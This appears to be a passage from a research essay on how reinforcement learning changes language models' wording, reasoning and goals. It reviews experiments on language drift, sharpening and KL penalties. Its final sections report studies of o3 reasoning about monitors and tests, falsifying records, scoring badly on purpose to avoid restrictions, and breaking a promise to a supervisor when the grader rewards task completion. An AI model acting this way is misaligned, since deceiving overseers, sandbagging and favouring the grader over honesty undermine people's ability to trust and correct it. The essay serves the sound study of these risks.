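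They also tested three versions of the small open model Olmo 3. The gap between the original text and its round-trip translation was larger in the instruction-following version than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning version. Post-training therefore seems to be responsible, but it includes supervised stages as well as reinforcement learning, and this comparison can't separate them. The trend also isn't always upward. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on several measures of difficulty in chat, coding and essays. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons, although the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in only eight of them.

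Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many of the sentences had two correct forms that differed in length by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". A correct sentence received a reward of 1, minus a penalty λ for each token. Some runs also had a KL penalty with coefficient β.

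If two correct forms differ by Δ tokens, the formula for the optimum from the first section gives

log-odds of the short form = log-odds in the starting model + λΔ/β.

With β = 0.04 and a one-token difference, λ = 0.01 multiplies the odds of the short form by about 1.3, and λ = 0.1 multiplies them by about 12. Without a KL penalty, the shift has no such limit and depends only on how long training continues.

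The results broadly followed this pattern. With a KL penalty, the preference for short forms rose gradually as λ increased. Without one, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions used in reinforcement learning. It also began to omit "that" in others, such as "was sure that". Only one of four unrelated choices shifted, towards "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", and only without a KL penalty.

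The runs with neither penalty may be the most relevant to language drift. Both forms earned the same reward and every run started from the same model, yet the final preference for the short form ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. A plausible cause is the same mechanism as in the red socks example. Some attempts in each batch fail for unrelated reasons, and whichever form is more common among the successes is reinforced slightly. That form then becomes more common in the next batch, and eventually the model hardly ever samples the other.

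The experiment was tiny, and every sentence in it was acceptable English, but it is unusually clean evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model to an extreme on a choice that does not affect the reward. The prior was not strong enough to prevent this, but the reward did not oppose the prior either.

### Matching causes to cases

R1-Zero is the best example of outcome-based training with no pressure on wording, because it had neither supervised fine-tuning nor a safety stage. Its poor starting point may have made its language mixing worse, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model also drifted, even though it started from readable examples.

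The evidence indicates that o3's changes of meaning arose during capabilities training, and most of its repetition seems to have come from safety training. The simplest explanation for the vocabulary GPT-5 shares with o3 is that GPT-5 inherited it, but this is a guess. Inheritance doesn't explain the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex, which were very rare in GPT-5, and there is no public evidence about what caused them. V3.2's shorthand is consistent with a length penalty acting on a human note-taking style.

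To separate these causes, a developer could train many copies of one base model on the same checkable tasks and vary one thing at a time:

- **The start.** Some copies begin from the raw base model, and others from brief training on readable reasoning.
- **Pressure on wording.** Some have a KL penalty or a language-consistency reward, and others have neither.
- **Length.** Some pay for each token.
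- **Safety training.** At the end, the developer fine-tunes a duplicate of each model on safety-related reasoning and compares it with the original.

Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds. If the runs settled on different odd words, as Clark and colleagues' runs settled on different grammar, the drift would be mostly accidental. If they all settled on the same words, something in the training must favour those words. Paraphrasing the reasoning into plain English partway through and letting the model continue would then test whether the words help it reach correct answers.

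DeepSeek's test of its language-consistency reward covers a small part of this design. But DeepSeek reported only language consistency and scores, so nobody knows whether words changed meaning in either version of the model.

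## When does reinforcement learning move a model far from its starting point?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces during training. Apart from random drift, it can move a model far from its starting point only if the model occasionally does something unusual that earns more reward, or if many small changes each earn a little more than the last.

### A behaviour must appear before training can reward it

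A behaviour that occurs in one in a million rollouts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million rollouts, so a behaviour this rare might have appeared about five times if it was relevant to every question. But each update used only about 510 rollouts, so nearly 2,000 updates would typically pass between appearances.

GRPO gives rare successes more weight. A single correct attempt in a group of 16 gets a weight of about +3.9, compared with +1.7 for each correct attempt when four are correct. When all 16 fail, every attempt has the average reward, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

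*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated world where an agent had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. Whether it learned depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new action, which researchers can estimate before training. Below a threshold, training only sharpened the agent's existing habits, while above it the agent learned the new action and used it under all the world's rules. The change was all or nothing because the agent had learned switching as a single shared mechanism, so a success under one rule strengthened it under the others. The experiment covers one kind of conflict in one artificial world, and the real language model the researchers examined, OLMo-3-7B, couldn't play whole games reliably enough to train.

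Tests on real language models support the same conclusion. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B was rewarded only if it produced a particular quotation in full. It gave the quotation almost no probability and never learned it. In a second test, on a single competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stalled near a 10% success rate, while a copy that had first learned a correct derivation by imitation reached about 85%.

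Long solutions make the problem worse. If a solution requires 20 particular choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and each additional choice doubles the expected number of attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that when the reward depends only on the outcome, any training method can need exponentially many scored attempts in the worst case to improve much on the base model.

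Training can avoid this limit by changing the model gradually. Suppose each update raises the odds of a behaviour by 5%. Starting from one in a million, the behaviour reaches even odds after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) updates, or about 283. R1-Zero's training was more than 30 times as long. But the calculation assumes that the model samples every intermediate step and that training rewards each one. A behaviour that appears once in 2,000 updates is too rare for training to reinforce it directly at every update, so the 5% increases have to come from rewarding something more common that resembles it or leads to it. Wording is well suited to gradual change because each rollout contains hundreds of small word choices, and training acts on all of them.

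*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives a controlled example. During pretraining, the models learned to solve problems through a series of small reductions. Reinforcement learning then built new strategies from these reductions by combining several into one step or doing them in parallel. This worked reliably only if pretraining had taught the model to link reductions into short chains. A model that had seen a similar share of reductions without the chaining did much worse.

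### Evidence that training stays close

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning damaged the models' other abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning that reached the same accuracy on the new task. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted the damage fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation among the language models.

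A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why this might happen. Researchers trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning let the network keep using the correct labels it already gave high probability, while supervised fine-tuning made it copy an arbitrary choice among the correct labels. When the researchers instead chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing output probabilities, supervised fine-tuning preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving old abilities therefore came from training on outputs that were already likely under the model.

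Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever always-successful policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent any policy, the result is the starting model with its wrong responses removed. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln(p), where p is the original success rate. That is 1.4 nats for a task the model originally solves one time in four, and about 14 nats for one it solves one time in a million. The theorem is therefore compatible with large changes on hard tasks.

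Real training can also go much further than the nearest solution. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment with positive texts, the nearest policy that always passed was about 1.8 nats from GPT-2, yet REINFORCE without a penalty ended 80 nats away. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the nearest solution would have kept the original balance between "knew that" and "knew", but some runs dropped one form completely. Sampling noise, which the theorem leaves out, probably caused this loss. Shenfeld and colleagues have good evidence that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning on outside examples, but this doesn't show that it won't drift. They say that the pattern is untested at frontier scale.

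Their way of predicting damage can also miss changes outside the new task. *RL Forgets!* (2026) points out that a KL penalty on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new task's data are similar enough to the old task's. A model could stay close to its starting point on mathematics and still change a good deal on dialogue, which isn't being measured.

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all. On every mathematics benchmark, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark,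 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For 24 of the 25 questions the base model got right, at least one chain of thought was sound.

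They also checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. The solutions resembled the base model's own more likely outputs. This is the opposite of language drift, in which a model starts to write text that its base model would be unlikely to produce. The check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, so it can't show that the trained model never wrote anything odd.

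Whether sharpening is inherent to reinforcement learning is less clear. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes the narrowing largely to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints, the models could solve more problems at large k. But Yue and colleagues also found narrowing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

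### What longer training adds

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and, as in R1-Zero's training, periodically replaced the penalty's reference model so that the penalty didn't keep the model close to its starting point. The second version of ProRL ran for 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt.

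Several of ProRL's developers co-wrote *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the trained models with their starting model one question at a time, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question depending on the benchmark.

| | Solved before and after | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
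| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Both versions lost more questions than they gained. On one hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL did better with one attempt (28% against 4%) but worse with 1,024 (30% against 40%). Its gains on three other kinds of puzzle look more like discovery, because it stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts.

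"Solved only after training" is a fairly loose test of whether a model has gained a new ability. A model that fails 8,192 times could have a true success rate as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The starting model might therefore have solved some of the 48 newly solved questions with more attempts. Likewise, the trained model might still be able to solve some of the questions it seemed to lose.

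*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProRL's performance levelled off after about 3,000 training steps and then got slightly worse. Performance improved again when training continued from that checkpoint with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16. The paper's explanation is that rewarding the correct options in a sample can take probability away from options outside it, including other correct ones. A correct option with a 1% probability is missing from about 85% of samples of 16, but from fewer than 1% of samples of 512. This could also explain why ProRL could no longer solve some questions that its starting model could.

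The number of training steps therefore poorly predicts how far a model can move, because two runs of the same length can differ greatly in how much they explore. These results also concern which problems the models solved, and a model can gain or lose solutions without changing how it uses words.

### A case where every probability is known

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data or how likely each strategy was before reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. The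 models reasoned entirely in chess moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of each legal move before and after this training.

If reinforcement learning did nothing but sharpen, the new probabilities would be proportional to the old ones raised to some power:

π_after(move) ∝ π_before(move)^α, with α > 1.

After 750 steps, uniform sharpening with the best single value of α accounted for only about 17% of the change in a 50-million-parameter model. Even when Shen and colleagues fitted α separately to each position, it typically accounted for about half.

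On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones. This helps explain why single-attempt accuracy rose while the larger models' success within 16 attempts barely changed.

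The experiment counted any move with a probability below 5% as part of the tail, a threshold far above one in a million. A move with a probability of 5% will appear in more than half of groups of 16 attempts, so training has plenty of chances to reward it. Making it certain would take only 3 nats. The experiment is good evidence against pure sharpening, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find moves the model would almost never try.

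Pretraining also continued to matter. The better a model had predicted human games before reinforcement learning, the better it did on puzzles afterwards. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. It should have weakened if reinforcement learning had been freeing the models from their starting points. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, though their experiments cover only a limited range of computing power.

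### A proof that drift has no limit

Unlike the work above, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study language drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a checked final answer. Their proxy for drift is how easily other models can follow the reasoning, and they argue that drift is a side effect of learning something new. They reason that a model can solve a familiar task by sharpening, which changes the model little. On an unfamiliar task, it has to find new behaviour, and its language may change too because the reward doesn't constrain its wording.

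They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( H(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ),

where H is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language. Nobody can calculate H, but it is enough for a proof that it exists.

This definition of drift puts the human distribution first in the KL divergence, whereas most of the earlier KL figures put the trained model first. It therefore mainly measures how much human writing the model has stopped producing, and is much less sensitive to how much inhuman writing it has started to produce. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and otherwise wrote exactly like a person would have a drift of only 0.7 nats, while a model that wrote perfect English but never made one particular mistake that people sometimes make would have infinite drift.

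Sullivan and Koller use this definition to prove three theorems:

- Outcome-based reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below some finite bound.
- Any limit on drift also lowers the highest reward that a model can reach.

The proof that reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift defines a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. It then mixes the starting model with a policy that always gives the right answer after the least human-like reasoning possible. As the second policy's share grows, reward never falls and drift increases without limit.

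The proof is valid, but it shows only that such a sequence exists. It includes no sampling or update rule, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a real run is to follow this path. A policy-gradient method would first have to sample the bizarre reasoning and then reward it more than ordinary reasoning that led to the same answer. Sullivan and Koller accept this, and write that reinforcement learning makes drift possible but does not itself cause it. The theorem essentially formalizes Dhruv Batra's comment that the Facebook agents had no reward for sticking to English.

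The bound on supervised fine-tuning is finite but can be enormous. If some text is a million times rarer in the training examples than in human writing, the bound in the proof is roughly a million nats or more. It also does little to prevent drift when the examples themselves are strange. The theorem is therefore compatible with Schoen's conclusion that supervised safety training produced most of o3's repetition. Sullivan and Koller say that a supervised run can drift more than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

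### When better answers count as drift

The theorem about reward has the most worrying implication. Sullivan and Koller conclude from it that developers must accept more and more language drift to keep advancing the frontier with reinforcement learning. But measured drift can also grow without limit because a model becomes more certain of its answers, even if its reasoning doesn't change.

Suppose that everyone who adds 3 and 4 writes the same correct working, but one person in ten miscopies the final answer as 8. A model writes the same working and answers 7 with probability q. Its drift is

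0.9 · ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − q)).

| Probability of answering 7 | Language drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

As the model stops making the copying error, its drift goes to infinity, but the working is the same in every row and a human could follow all of it.

The example also shows that a limit on drift might reduce reward very little. A limit of 1.06 nats would still let the model answer correctly all but one time in a million. To reach even 10 nats, the model would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 10⁴⁵. The theorem guarantees some loss of reward, but the loss could be too small to notice. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep the trade-off is, and they haven't yet tested this theorem experimentally.

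They anticipate the objection that the drift may be entirely in the answers, and reply that changing the answers while leaving the reasoning alone is still language drift. For example, on a task that people usually get wrong, a model might keep writing the reasoning that leads people to wrong answers but then give correct ones. They argue that the reasoning must then have come to mean something different.

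This is a good argument about that case, and it describes the kind of semantic drift that would be hard to detect. It doesn't apply to the adding example, where the working supports the answer 7 throughout. It also doesn't cover a model that learns to write only the rare human solutions that are correct. That model would use words in their normal senses, but its measured drift would increase as it stopped making the common mistakes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires less readable reasoning.

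### Three small models on one set of problems

Sullivan and Koller tested their idea about unfamiliar tasks on GSM8K with three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and separately with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. After choosing the best settings, they repeated each kind of training with five random seeds.

The base models often invented further questions after answering the original one. Training and testing counted only the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also recorded how often the first of several answers was right. No response counts toward both figures, so their sum roughly shows what each base model could already do.

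| Model | Base: last answer right | Base: first answer right | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 6% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 1% | 2% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 20% | 41% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, so roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Sullivan and Koller classify this as sharpening. They take the gains of Llama and Gemma, which started with much less ability, as evidence of new behaviour.

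To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller showed three other small models the first 10% of each chain of thought, then the first 20% and so on, without the original question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. They then summed the differences between the two training methods across these lengths. A negative total means that the text from reinforcement learning was harder for these models to follow. The totals were similar (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01) when they compared versions with about the same accuracy.

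The pattern matches the prediction, but the evidence is thin. The results come from only one dataset, and Qwen was the only model that mainly sharpened. Qwen also differs from the other models in size, developer and pretraining data, any of which might have kept its reasoning readable. In addition, an unfamiliar task is, almost by definition, one where the model has a weak prior, so the results fit the weak-start objection about as well as they fit the claim that discovery causes drift. Training one base model on several tasks, some familiar and some not, would be a better test.

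The task wasn't very unfamiliar, either. Llama's last answer was right about 2% of the time before training, and each group had 64 or 128 attempts, so many groups would have included a success. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded too rarely for training to move it far. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where a model can't improve just by sharpening its existing behavior but still succeeds often enough to learn.

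The legibility scores also compare the two trained versions with each other rather than with the base model. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate clear human solutions, which may have made them easier to follow than the base model. Some of the gap could come from that improvement, not from drift during reinforcement learning. The scores depend on when the calculations appear, too. After reinforcement learning, Llama often began by restating the facts of the problem, which can delay the point at which a reader can guess the answer.

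The published examples are much less strange than "vantage parted illusions". Llama's sentences are mostly grammatical but repetitive, and they sometimes refer to the wrong thing. In a problem about a $100 grooming bill, it wrote "The cost of the dog is $100." This could be the start of a shift in meaning, or just a small model's mistake.

In a final test, Sullivan and Koller used models trained with other random seeds as the readers. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning interpreted one another's output less well than those trained by imitation, while the reverse was true for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. Part of the difference may come from the readers' ability, since reinforcement learning produced weaker versions of Llama and Gemma but a stronger version of Qwen. Ability is probably not the whole explanation,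 though, because the differences went in the same directions when accuracy was similar.

If the runs went in different directions, accidental drift is more plausible, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with grammar. But different directions don't prove that the changes were useless, because several private codes might work equally well, just as two agents can succeed with either the human meanings of their messages or the swapped ones.

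## Does drift in wording show that strategies or goals will drift?

Training acts very differently on choices that affect the reward than on choices that don't. This weakens the argument from language drift, which depends on the assumption that if training can change a model's language, it can change its strategies and goals in the same way.

### Choices that the reward ignores

Suppose a model is solving an equation, and a program scores only its final answer. The model chooses whether to write "check" or "verify", and whether to substitute its answer back into the equation. The choice of word is a free dimension because it doesn't affect the reward. Substituting the answer catches mistakes, so that choice is a rewarded dimension.

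Let *p* be the probability that the model makes the substitution, and Δ the expected reward it gains by doing so. The slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of substituting is

p(1 − p)Δ.

Δ is zero for the choice between "check" and "verify", so training doesn't push the model toward either word on average. Single updates can still shift the model toward one by chance, which is probably why Clark and colleagues' runs settled on different grammar.

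Random shifts add up more slowly than a steady push. If each update shifts the log-odds of a word by about 0.05 in a random direction, the typical net shift after 10,000 updates is 0.05 × √10,000, or 5. That would turn even odds into about 150 to 1. If a rewarded choice gets the same random shifts plus a steady push of 0.005 per update, the push adds up to 50 over the same period. Although each push is a tenth the size of a random shift, their total overtakes the typical net random shift after about 100 updates. Real updates shrink as a choice becomes one-sided, so these figures are only illustrative.

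If nothing in training kept a model's language close to human language, that language could drift without the reward having to overcome the pretrained prior. A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, 1a3orn's post about DeepSeek V3.2, says this happened with o3, whose writing slowly changed because "nothing incentivized it" to stay humanlike.

Random drift is also unlikely to produce behavior that the base model almost never shows. A shift of 5 in the log-odds would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million choice only to about one in 7,000. Drift mostly changes how often the model picks among options that were already fairly common, although many small changes in a long passage can add up to text that is very unlikely under the base model.

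In some of the early cases, though, the drifted language earned more reward. The broken summaries scored higher on ROUGE, and the executor that took "swordman" to mean "spearman" won more games. Because the reward overcame a prior in these cases, they are better evidence that a reward could also pull a strategy away from human habits, but only where the unusual strategy earns more reward.

### Could goals be just as free?

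One reply is that much more than wording can vary without changing the reward. Different valid proofs of a theorem earn the same score, as do the same actions taken from different motives, so a model's goals might be free to drift too.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that training could favour equally if they produce the same behaviour during training. A model might want reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and seek reward to gain influence. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users and hard-coding expected test results.

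Actions can also be free. In the comments on 1a3orn's typology of strange reasoning, emanuelr gives the example of a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after it has landed. emanuelr attributes this to the trained policy staying close to the random policy it started from. So the example also shows that a free choice can stay as it was before training, especially if a KL penalty holds it there.

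The counter-reply is that most changes in strategy do affect the result. A program still runs if a model puts a random word in a code comment, but a random change to the code itself will probably break it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris use similar reasoning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They predict whether training will favour a motive by working out which actions it would lead to, and how far those actions would help the motive keep its influence over the model's behaviour in deployment. A random change of motive that makes the model worse at its tasks will tend to disappear.

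This protects strategies well against random drift, but not against replacement by an inhuman strategy that works better. It protects goals only when they change an action that affects the score. Two models could behave identically on every training task and still act differently if nobody were grading them.

Drift in wording doesn't show that goals would drift as easily. Training can accidentally reinforce any word in a rollout, but it can't select for a change of motive that doesn't affect the rollout. Such a change could only arise as a side effect of another change.

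A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects to the argument that models with hidden long-term goals are especially likely because so many such goals are possible. The commenter says that counting possible goals is meaningless without an explanation of which motives a neural network tends to learn. For example, random strings vastly outnumber English sentences, but even o3 at its strangest mostly writes real words.

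### Does the drifted text do any work?

Whether wording can drift without affecting reward depends partly on whether the odd text is useful. If it helps the model reach correct answers, the reward has been shaping the language all along and overrode the pretrained prior on wording.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of the text in a chain of thought is a leftover from training. This is close to the spandrel explanation. The post's main example is a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as favouring a certain nationality. Early in training, the model might approve the right applicant by chance after writing some irrelevant reasoning. Training would then reinforce both the approval and the reasoning. Later, the model might learn to apply the rule without writing anything about it, but nothing in training would push it to drop the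 old text.

To test this, the experiment made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time with its usual reasoning and 73.6% without it, or 81.3% without it when the instructions also asked for just a recommendation. The post concludes that the model can mostly do the work without its reasoning, and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That seems a little generous, because random guessing would match the rule half the time, and the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

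Text can also be useful without meaning anything. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so extra tokens give it more computation. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Jose suggests that o3-style text might help similarly, by giving the model more passes to reason internally. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology noticed that the dots in GPT-5's published reasoning nearly always came in blocks of 16. The model can't be using blocks of a fixed length to count anything, but they could still give it extra computation.

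It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a model to use filler. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) notes that models needed dense supervision to learn to use meaningless tokens, and that pause tokens helped models that had been pretrained with them. A single reward at the end of a long rollout gives much less guidance than dense supervision.

Text that looks like reasoning may help a model for reasons other than its meaning. To test this, *Beyond Semantics* trained models from scratch on formal problems. Quanta Magazine reports that when Subbarao Kambhampati's lab replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, performance on a formal task did not suffer. These models were specially trained, so the result may not apply to a large model that learned to reason from human text.

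The most direct way to test whether odd text is useful is to remove it. When Jose cut off models' reasoning at the point where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, but cutting off ordinary reasoning also lowers accuracy. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models that kept only the first quarter of their reasoning lost a little more than half of their correct answers, while those that kept the first three quarters lost almost none. A fall in accuracy therefore means little unless we know how much text was removed and how far through its reasoning the model was.

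Even if drifted text can be removed without harm, so can some plain English reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each step of a chain of thought affected the final answer. About 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect. Across the models, most of the ineffective steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its own work.

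Paraphrasing the odd text in plain English of the same length would be a better test, because the model would keep any benefit from the extra tokens. Claude Mythos Preview did just as well with paraphrased reasoning, but its reasoning was already readable. Outsiders can't run the test on o3 because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. For now, o3's repetitions look more like a by-product than an efficient private language, but some of the odd text may still help the model.

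### What changed in o3 besides its wording

OpenAI's study of o3's capabilities training tracked the model's wording, reasoning and actions through the same run, which makes it unusually helpful here. As words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" took on new meanings, the model also reasoned more about what might be monitoring or scoring it.

During a part of o3's training that included no alignment tasks, the share of responses in which it said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. OpenAI also measured metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the story in the prompt. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

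Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length hardly changed. In another test, the model was told that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about being tested increased over training in this version, but not in one where a *low* score would prevent deployment.

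The model's actions changed less. In a test where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change. The rate was high throughout, so the result isn't reassuring about the model's honesty. In many of the other alignment tests, misaligned actions increased or stayed about as common.

OpenAI also checked whether the model's character had changed more broadly. The model searched for grading programs more often as training went on, but successful reward hacking remained very rare across its training tasks. OpenAI found no case of the model adopting a malicious persona, and the model gave no misaligned answers to a set of questions that had exposed such personas in other models. This counts against the idea that training was moving the model away from its pretrained prior in general, in its goals as well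 as its language.

Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the end of this part of capabilities training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Submitting an impossible coding task as finished | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |

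The first row could mean that the model became more honest, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

### Were the transcripts read fairly?

Nostalgebraist has criticized the idea of metagaming. A language model receives only text, without being told which parts of the situation it is supposed to think about. To answer well, it often has to work out who wrote the text and what they wanted. Some test writers would want a model to consider how its answer will be graded, while others would call that metagaming. What counts as metagaming therefore depends partly on what the researchers had in mind.

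In one of OpenAI's transcripts, for example, o3 saw a benchmark question inside a second question, which asked whether the text was part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. o3 considered who might have written this and tried to remember which dataset it came from. Nostalgebraist found the question so ambiguous that finding the intended answer meant searching the dataset's paper, so it seems reasonable for o3 to have tried something similar from memory.

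Schoen replied that he had included the transcript to show how tangled the reasoning could become, and that he should have explained this better. In clearer examples, the model's reasoning includes concerns about monitors that aren't mentioned in its task. He also pointed out that the post doesn't call metagaming harmful in itself, though he agreed that the definition is loose.

Given this criticism, the rise from 2% to 20.6% may not show a change in goals, because a model that became better at recognizing artificial tests would show the same rise. But that explanation fits the deployment test less well, since the increase there appeared only if a high score would have bad consequences for the model. To learn more about the model's goals, researchers would need to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

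### Does the model follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with checkpoints from the same o3 run. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what different authorities wanted but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences. They did this rather than state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a model might not believe the prompt or might treat it as a trap.

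The documents always put two authorities in conflict. If a model learned only that the grader rewards a certain programming style, it might assume that users like that style too. So one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of A when the grader rewards A − rate of A when the grader rewards B.

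For example, if the two copies use style A in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model favoured users.

Højmark and colleagues tested three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in o3's capabilities training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's lead over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

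They then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
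|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often. At the late one, only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. The gap between the two sets also grew in the test about falsifying records.

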